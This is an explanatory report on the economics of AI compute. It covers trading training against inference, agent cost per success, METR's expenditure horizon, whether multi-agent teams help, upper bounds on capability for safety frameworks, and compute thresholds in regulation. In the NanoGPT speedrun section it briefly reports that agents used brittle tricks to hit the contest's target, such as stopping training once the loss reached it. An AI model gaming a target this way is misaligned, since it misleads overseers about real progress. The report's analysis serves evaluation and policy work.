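For a given loss, it is possible to calculate the model size and number of training tokens that minimize lifetime compute, which is the compute for training and inference together. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens is close to the best split for training alone. If users will need 100 billion tokens, the calculation gives a model of 6 billion parameters trained on 325 billion tokens, which has the same loss and uses less than 1% less lifetime compute than the 7-billion-parameter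 model. If users will need 10 trillion tokens, it gives 2 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which saves more than half.

Reasoning models add a third choice, the number of tokens r written per query. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* extends the Chinchilla law with a penalty for making too few attempts, which shrinks as a power of their number. The example below uses the same form for reasoning length. Suppose that the chance p of a right answer follows

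−ln p = 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366 + 5/√r

The penalties for size and data are those of the Chinchilla replication, used here as a stand-in for the effect on a task, and the reasoning penalty is invented. The developer has 10²⁵ FLOP for the model's whole life and expects Q queries. The best choice follows in four steps:

1. Write down the budget: 6ND + 2NrQ = 10²⁵.
2. Find what 1% more of each thing costs. A 1% larger model costs 1% of the whole budget, because it makes both training and running dearer. Training on 1% more text costs 1% of the training part, and reasoning for 1% longer costs 1% of the inference part.
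3. Make the gains proportional to those costs. The gains are 0.348 times the size penalty, 0.366 times the data penalty and 0.5 times the reasoning penalty. At the best choice, they stand in the same ratio as the whole budget, the training part and the inference part.
4. Solve these conditions together with the budget, by trial and error or by computer.

| Expected queries | Parameters | Training tokens | Reasoning tokens per query | Share spent on training | Right answers |
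|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 79 billion | 10 trillion | 32,000 | 49% | 87% |
| 10 billion | 34 billion | 15 trillion | 10,000 | 31% | 83% |
| 100 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 3,400 | 18% | 77% |

When the number of queries grows a hundredfold, the best model is about a seventh of the size, trains on two and a half times as much text and reasons for about a tenth as long. Accuracy falls because the same budget has to cover far more queries. If a developer kept the 79-billion-parameter model, the budget would allow only about 325 reasoning tokens per query, and the model would get 68% right, compared with 77% for the smaller model.

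Experiments support the shift towards small models, though only at very small scale. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* compares models with equal budgets for training and for inference. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, a heavily trained model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of questions, while the best model near the Chinchilla ratio, with 455 million, solved 27.3%. The small model scored higher on all eight tasks. But its inference budget allowed about 27 attempts per question, against 2 for the larger model, and the scores measure coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt. A user would need a reliable checker to get the full benefit.

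Extra reasoning can also use compute inefficiently on questions that don't need it. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models fine-tuned to reason at length with models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. On general multiple-choice tests, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning models also generated 7 to 15 times as much text as ordinary models of the same size.

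Counting dollars instead of operations favours small models further, because chips run far below their peak speed when they generate text. Sardana and colleagues assume that training achieves 50% of peak speed and generation 1%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and about 5 trillion tokens of use, the two methods give:

| What the developer minimises | Parameters | Training tokens | Saving |
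|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 16.4 billion | 3.3 trillion | 16% |
| Dollars | 8.6 billion | 12.1 trillion | 58% |

The 1% is at the low end of reported speeds, so the saving in dollars will often be smaller.

Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, but laws fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the extra text would help, which is a reason for caution about very small models. The 12-billion-parameter model in the worked example has about 2,100 tokens per parameter, so the best model for 100 billion queries is probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

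## What agents achieve for each dollar spent

Token counts leave out much of what an agent costs. An agent that speeds up training code, for example, must also run experiments on rented chips, and its failed runs cost money too. A 40% success rate is worth much more at $1 per attempt than at $1,000, so judging an agent requires plotting its performance against the money spent.

### The cost of a success

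AISI and the security company Irregular track the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that on hard cybersecurity tasks, this figure first falls as the budget grows and then rises. It falls at first because almost every run on a tiny budget ends too soon, and it rises later because much of the extra money goes into runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or faces a problem it can't solve.

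The next table uses invented figures for an agent that stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Spending limit per run | Success rate | Average spent per run | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | $1.00 | $50 | – |
| $4 | 20% | $3.60 | $18 | $14 |
| $16 | 40% | $11.80 | $30 | $41 |

Raising the limit lowers the cost per success as long as each extra success costs less than the average so far. A company buying routine work would choose the $4 limit here. An evaluator who wants to know which tasks the agent can do at any cost needs a limit of $16 or more, because half of the successes appear only above $4.

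Single runs are fairly cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged from under $1 on easy tasks to $20 on most hard ones, with a few tasks near $100. Repetition makes evaluation expensive. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 for one model.

### Agents and human experts

In 2024, METR compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* describes one task in which the numbers a neural network uses to represent its tokens are in scrambled order, and the agent or expert has to repair the network. Engineers need about eight hours to do decently on such tasks.

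With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. In PaperBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of reproducing published machine-learning research, an agent also led in the early hours, and people overtook it after about a day.

RE-Bench also plotted scores against money, but its costs left out the computing that experiments use. METR's next comparison of this kind included it.

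### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR introduced a measure called an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The method has four steps:

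1. Estimate what human progress costs. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind every record. After METR scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' recollections, they came to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.
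2. Measure the agent's curve. METR started six models from a record of March 2026, with a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and chips.
3. Retest the results. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times.
4. Find where the curves cross. An agent whose gains level off at 1.3% meets the human line at 1.3 × $2,500, or about $3,300.

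Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of about $3,300 and GPT-5.5 one of about $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were noise and disappeared on retesting. METR gives the overall range as $0 to $3,000.

Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The agents always had 32 chips available and probably used them wastefully. METR expects a better set-up to cut the cost but hardly change the horizon, because the agents' curves had largely flattened by the time they met the human line.

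The assumed cost of human work matters much more:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people can gain 1% for $1,000, they overtake the agents almost immediately. The true human cost is probably above METR's central figure, since the estimate excludes the research papers contestants used and the time they spent thinking about and discussing ideas in general. The horizon of $14,400 is more than METR spent on any run, so it also relies on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress.

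#### Why a second run adds little

An agent that beats people at a budget of $1,000 doesn't achieve twice the gain when it is run twice for $2,000. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches strips them quickly, and a second agent with the same reach finds little left. The horizon should therefore be shorter on problems where other agents have already worked. This was partly true here, because an AI system had produced at least one of the earlier records.

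The agents mostly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution. The contest's maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but those ideas produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other ideas were brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that loads the training data, which is the kind of change people often contribute.

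#### What the measure can support

A manager who can hire both agents and people should switch to people before spending reaches the horizon, once another dollar would bring more progress if spent on people than on the agent. The horizon therefore overstates how much to spend on the agent. METR also notes that it tested agents working alone, and that people assisted by agents might do better than either. The method needs a problem on which progress comes in small, regular steps, and its results would be misleading if a developer had already trained its model on the contest. METR discarded some earlier runs from an older starting point because the models seemed to remember records that people had set later.

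The results are good evidence that agents improved, since the newer models made real gains where the older ones made none. The dollar figures are much less certain, and they come from one small contest where human work cost about $250,000 in total. Even the longest horizon was only about 1% of that. People still did better than agents at large budgets in July 2026, as they had on RE-Bench and PaperBench. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so people probably now need a larger budget to overtake agents. If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined.

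### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

METR's time horizon isn't tied to a budget. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) argues that longer horizons might therefore come partly from spending more on each task. To test this, Ord divides what an agent spends on a task at its 50% time horizon by the hours the task takes a person. An agent that spends $26 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $13 an hour, however long the agent takes.

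Ord read these costs off a chart by METR that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with spending:

| Worker | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest and where their curves flattened. Ord concludes that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall further and further behind the trend. Ord considers the evidence only moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an expensive older model.

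#### Greenblatt's reply

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons an agent's bill can rise. The agent may be doing bigger tasks, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same work. Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of the human cost. If the next model does ten-hour tasks for $60 each, the bill is ten times as large but still 5% of the human cost, and progress of this kind can continue. If the next model needs $600 for each ten-hour task, it costs 50% as much as a person, and another tenfold rise in that percentage would make it more expensive than a person.

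Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, with exceptions such as some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The curves in the post are made up for illustration, so the post offers a way to test Ord's claim but no evidence against it.

Greenblatt also expects that, where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute will over some range double the length of task an agent can do. Each doubling then raises the cost per hour of task length fourfold. An agent that starts at 5% of the human cost would reach 20% after one doubling and 80% after two, and a third would make it more expensive than a person.

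#### Agents stopped early

The method behind METR's chart understates what a small budget can buy. METR ran each agent with one large budget and then counted which tasks it had finished by each level of spending, treating unfinished runs as failures. An agent that knew it had only $1 might work differently and submit an answer sooner. GPT-5 often held its answer back until its budget had nearly run out, so little of its earlier work shows up in the chart.

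Greenblatt raised this objection in the discussion that followed, and Ord accepted it. Ord had pointed out that the curves of several OpenAI reasoning models cross, so a newer model isn't cheaper than an older one at every task length. This is evidence against Greenblatt's view that efficiency improves steadily, but the curves could also cross because the models submit their answers at different points.

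A later reanalysis of METR's data avoided the problem by estimating the cost of each run. On tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, successful runs by the leading models cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share showed no upward trend from older to newer models. Even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no cost limit.

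The reanalysis also explains much of the gap between the two results. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of over $10 for a horizon in that range. A model's estimated horizon depends partly on its successes on much longer tasks, so the budget must also cover those expensive runs. Ord's method then divides this budget by the shorter horizon.

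This is better evidence than the chart because it covers more models and estimates what actual runs cost. It supports Greenblatt's main point that METR's trend was not driven by agents costing a rising share of what humans cost. The 3% figure is less certain. Successful runs are probably cheaper than typical ones, and including failures noticeably raised the costs of early reasoning models such as o1 and o3. If half of the runs fail and cost as much as the successes, each success costs about 6% of the human price, excluding the cost of checking which runs failed.

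### Larger evaluation budgets

An evaluator's spending limit affects both how capable agents look and how fast they seem to improve. Raising the limit on AISI's cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold and made the trend among the leading models of the past year about 60% steeper. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller limit. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months.

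The token limit grew twentyfold and the time horizon only sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. By Greenblatt's distinction, part of the gain therefore came from allowing more tokens relative to the size of the task. Still, even the most expensive of AISI's own runs in the study with Irregular cost less than half an hour of an engineer's time at Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

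Low token limits are most misleading on long tasks, where an agent may fail because its budget is too small rather than because it lacks the ability. AISI estimates that one simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

How much a larger budget adds also depends on the starting budget. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. But most of that gain came within the budgets that published evaluations already allow, and larger budgets added very little.

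Agents also might not use a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit as many answers as they liked without telling them which were right, and ended a run when the agent kept repeating itself. On four of five benchmarks, over 90% of runs ended because of repetition, before the budget ran out. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs ran out of tokens, so a larger budget could help more there.

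### Adding more agents

The simplest way to use several agents is to split the budget among independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs given a tenth of the tokens each. In the second column of scores, a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
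| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget across ten runs helped most on questions that need no tools, where even a short run can produce a full answer. On the other three benchmarks it helped only near the largest budgets tested, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long run. The gains are smaller in practice, because a user would have to recognise which of the ten answers is right.

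#### Teams that communicate

Agents can also divide the work and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The teams and the single agents had the same tools, instructions and maximum budget. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

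| Kind of task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams lowered the score by 0.3%, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator combines what they find. In the crafting game, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and makes the object in three steps. Teams gave these steps to separate agents and used up their budget on messages.

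Kim and colleagues report that extra agents tend to lower the score once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, because the losses from coordination outweigh what a team can gain on the remaining failures. This threshold is only a loose guide. A team did better than a single agent at office work, where the single agent scored well above 45%, while a team with a coordinator did much worse at command-line work, where the single agent scored below 45%. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately seems to be a better guide.

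Teams look even worse when judged by cost. They took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent, depending on the design. The design that did best in financial analysis took 285% more turns on average. If every turn cost the same, scoring 81% higher with that many turns would mean about half as many successes per dollar.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team, all working without tools, on questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same number of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single agents scored 29% on average and teams that debated their answers scored 37%. With 500 tokens, the averages were 39% and 38%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

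Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team passes on. Since the team produces M from C, the messages can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of C. Real models miss details in long or cluttered inputs, so a team that filters the material can outperform a single agent. The inequality also doesn't apply to teams whose members gather new information with tools, as the financial analysts did.

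Large teams seem most promising when a task splits into parts and a program can check each one. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write software and a proof that it is correct. When the system divided the proof into smaller goals and its agents shared their progress, giving more budget to one team worked better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, starting a second copy became better at about 22 calls. Conversations with customers offer no such check, and *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that anyone who proposes using a team for them should have to show that it helps.

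## Setting an upper bound on an agent's performance within a budget

A measured score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, but safety rules often need an upper bound. This is the most anyone could achieve with the model using stated amounts of money, work and time.

An upper bound can apply to one finished model or to any model that could be trained within a compute budget. For a finished model, the quantity to bound is the highest score anyone could get from it on a set of tasks with, say, two engineer-weeks of elicitation work, $10 of inference per task and five days. For a training budget of, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, it is the highest score the best model trained within that budget could get under the same limits. This score is at least as high as the one for any single model trained within the budget, because the developer can also choose the architecture, data and post-training. Both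 scores depend on whether only one answer counts or someone can check many attempts, so the bound has to specify which.

### Averages, records and percentiles

We can't answer either question from an average trend. Models built on the same base share its pretraining compute, but their scores vary widely with the quality of their later training. If hobbyists publish many carelessly trained versions of a base model, the average falls even though the best achievable score hasn't changed.

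The highest recorded score is also flawed, because it tends to rise with the number of models tested. Suppose that scores at one level of compute follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 10 models will score about 48% on average and the best of 1,000 about 56%, even if developers trained them all equally well.

A record score can also be spurious. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The next best version of the same base model scored 36%. Such a gap may mean that the developer trained the model for the test or that the test questions leaked, though the researchers didn't investigate this case.

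They therefore estimate the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. Only 2% of models should score above it, and a single outlier hardly changes it. In the bell-curve example, that percentile is a score of about 50%, regardless of the number of models.

### A frontier fitted to thousands of models

The frontier is an S-curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute C:

q(C) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + b·log₁₀ C)))

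Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, a sets the curve's position and b its steepness. To place the curve at the 98th percentile, the fitting program minimizes a total penalty: 0.98 times the distance to each model above the curve, plus 0.02 times the distance to each model below. Raising the curve slightly reduces the penalty by 0.98 per unit for each model above and increases it by 0.02 per unit for each model below. These changes balance when 2% of the models are above the curve.

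Zhang and colleagues fitted such curves to open-weight models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested thousands of them in the same way until March 2025. C counts only the pretraining of the base model, but the scores also reflect post-training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Frontier at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
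| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the set | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

#### How the frontier did on later models

The researchers divided the models into four periods by date and used the curve from each period to predict the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a loose margin, because a 2-point miss can mean that 4% of models are above the curve, twice as many as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The later periods were only three months long, so the test is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

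A longer test used about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Nearly all the best scores still fell below the old curves, and the main exceptions were in mathematics. In a separate fit based on model size and date, the frontier for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hard MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the table's 53.9% for MATH was far too low by 2026.

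Post-training explains part of the contrast. Base models were already close to the frontier on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A frontier based on pretraining compute should therefore stay accurate longer for knowledge than for abilities that developers are still learning to train. Among the mostly closed models that Epoch AI tracks, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, while scores on two mathematics benchmarks showed no pattern.

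### A worked bound

To set an upper bound on the GPQA score of any model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP, an evaluator can multiply the odds of a correct answer by a factor for each source of improvement missing from the data.

1. **Choose the budget.** The evaluator allows 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, two engineer-weeks of elicitation, about 8,000 reasoning tokens per question and one submitted answer.
2. **Read the frontier.** It is 42.4%, or odds of 0.74.
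3. **Add a margin for elicitation.** METR's 2024 work on GPT-4 multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4. Those were agent tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide to science questions.
4. **Add a margin for inference.** The leaderboard scores GPQA by checking which listed option a model finds most probable, which leaves no room for long reasoning. In OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, going from the shortest to the longest reasoning setting roughly doubled the odds on GPQA Diamond.
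5. **Remove gains already counted.** The frontier includes fine-tuned models, so ordinary post-training gets no further margin. Neither does step-by-step prompting, because the margin for reasoning covers it. METR's gain came partly from choosing among eight possible actions at each step, which is itself extra inference. Some overlap therefore remains, but it makes the bound too high rather than too low.
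6. **Set an expiry date.** Three months matches the tests on later models. Refitting can be fairly cheap, since Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation cost by testing the most informative models, and with 5% for GPQA.
7. **State the uncertainty.** A second calculation with larger margins shows how much the answer depends on them.

| | Central estimate | Cautious estimate |
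|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 42% | 42% |
| After the elicitation margin | 51% (odds × 1.4) | 60% (odds × 2) |
| After the inference margin | 67% (odds × 2) | 85% (odds × 4) |

The cautious multipliers are judgements, since nobody has measured the largest gain that two weeks of work could bring. The estimate also depends on the scale used. GPQA has four options per question, and if we remove the expected share of lucky guesses before applying the central multipliers and then add it back, the estimate is 59% instead of 67%. An evaluator who must not underestimate the model should use the 85% and say that it comes from judgement rather than from a statistical confidence level.

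The same steps apply to agents, but they require agent data, which is much scarcer. The evaluator would also have to set a budget for tools and experiments, and extend the inference margin to runs of millions of tokens.

### What happens when the models reason

In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP reached 70% on GPQA Diamond by reasoning at length, 28 points above the frontier of 42.4%. That score is slightly above the worked example's central estimate but well below its cautious one. The comparison is a weak test of the example, because one of the example's margins came from GPQA Diamond results.

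The comparison isn't exact, because GPQA Diamond is a selected part of GPQA, the leaderboard uses a broader version, and the models' training compute only approximately equaled 10²⁴ FLOP. But longer reasoning alone raised the smaller gpt-oss model's GPQA Diamond score by 15 points, so the choice of questions probably explains only a small part of the gap. Better training since March 2025 may explain some of the rest.

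Zhang and colleagues had found that their GPQA frontier held for newer models, including gpt-oss. The results are compatible because that study tested the new models with the leaderboard's old procedure. The frontier predicted the upper limit of scores under that procedure well, but it was a poor bound on what the same models could do when they reasoned before answering. Reports of a bound should therefore include the test procedure as well as the training budget.

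### The 2025 forecasts of agent scores

Forecasts of agents' scores give a second check on such methods. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how the best agents would do in January 2026. Developers of most leading models no longer published training compute, so the forecast used release dates instead. It used a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, from its release date. It then used an S-curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score.

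On older data from 38 models, this method's errors for leading models were about 9.5 points. Predicting scores directly from compute gave errors of about 12 points, and predicting Elo from compute and then scores from Elo gave errors of almost 20 points. But some of the test windows were only two months long, and few models were at the frontier.

Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with one simple scaffold to make a low forecast, and added the best public results to make a high one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

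| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best result by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast held as an upper bound for software, but the cybersecurity result exceeded it by 16 points. The low forecasts can't be checked directly against these results, which came from agents with much stronger elicitation. RE-Bench had no high forecast because there was no public result with strong elicitation. Its result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

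The Cybench failure shows that a small gap between the high and low forecasts doesn't necessarily mean there is little room for improvement. The gap was 33 points for SWE-bench but only 11 for Cybench, probably because far fewer people had worked on eliciting Cybench performance, as Pimpale and colleagues noted at the time. An evaluator who used the 11-point gap as the elicitation margin would have set the bound too low.

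Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the new reasoning models. In the survey, people who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often expected developers to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend.

SWE-bench scores rose in jumps. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, had predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026. Their date was accurate to within weeks, although their curve was 6 points too high in January.

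Their forecast date for reaching 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Mythos Preview scored 100% that April, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. A smooth trend that is right on average can still fail as an upper bound, because a bound must hold even when performance jumps above the trend.

### Margins in safety frameworks

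A safety framework is a developer's commitment to add safeguards when its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. A developer can show that a model is dangerous with one successful demonstration, but to show that it is below a danger level, the developer needs an upper bound on its performance that stays valid until the next test.

Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model scores 50%. With the central multipliers from the worked example, the upper bound is 74% and the developer may proceed, but with the cautious multipliers it is 89% and the developer must add safeguards. Because the choice of multipliers can change the decision, the framework should set them before the test. If an attacker could try many times and easily recognise a success, the starting score should be the share of tasks the model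 completes at least once in many attempts, rather than its success rate on a single attempt.

The upper bound also needs a margin for progress made between tests. At the rates Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's pretraining loss, a margin equal to a 0.02 reduction in loss would have covered eleven months of progress at the pace before February 2026, but covers only about seven weeks at the pace after it.

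Forecasters have underestimated at least one such danger level. In the survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, which it did. One event can't prove that 30% was a bad estimate, but Epoch AI finds that respondents underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training. The median forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy were 60% and 65%, and OpenAI also raised those ratings, from low to medium.

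Some frameworks now rely less on a single cut-off. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling fixed safety levels in or out, and more on broad risk reports. A report can include margins and doubts that a yes-or-no level omits, but it also leaves more to the developer's judgement.

### Compute thresholds

Governments can't test a model before it is trained, but they can require developers to declare a large training run before it starts. The compute threshold they choose is an implicit bound, since they are assuming that models trained with less compute are unlikely to be dangerous enough to need the rule.

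| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | The order's rules for frontier models applied |
| Anthropic's recommendation since June 2026 | 10²⁵ | Regulation would cover large developers' models |
| MIRI proposal | 10²² | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight |
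| MIRI proposal | 10²⁴ | Training is prohibited |
| MIRI proposal, post-training only | 10²³ | Post-training is prohibited |

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that training-compute thresholds are appealing because large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can find the few companies that conduct them and leave everyone else alone. But these rules target pretraining, and reasoning models gain much of their ability elsewhere. The EU law does count all the compute used for training, and it lets the European Commission designate a model because of its capabilities. Caputo still expects the numerical threshold to matter most in practice, because regulators have too few resources to evaluate every model. He recommends increasing transparency and also monitoring data, inference compute and new algorithms.

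The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. This is strict by current standards, since pretraining the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model took about four times as much. Ruiloba Portilla argues that such thresholds should account for gains from longer reasoning, but still finds compute limits useful because those gains eventually run out.

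Distillation is a harder problem for these limits. A developer could let a permitted model reason at length, keep its best outputs and train a new model of similar size on them. A rule that counts only the final training run would leave out the compute used to generate that data. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year, which would make distillation cheaper. But the estimates vary widely, and no public data show how far developers have taken the method.

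A training-compute threshold can include margins, just as a score can. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If later methods need a third of the compute and longer reasoning is equivalent to 10 times as much training compute, the threshold has to fall to 10²⁶/(3 × 10), or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The factor of 3 is an assumption. The factor of 10 is the compute-equivalent gain that Ruiloba Portilla cites for reasoning models on science and mathematics. Gains on other tasks may be much smaller, and a lower threshold also covers more harmless models.

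#### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training.

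McCandlish argues that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders assume, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could therefore miss capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than its competitors, since it believes it trains more efficiently.

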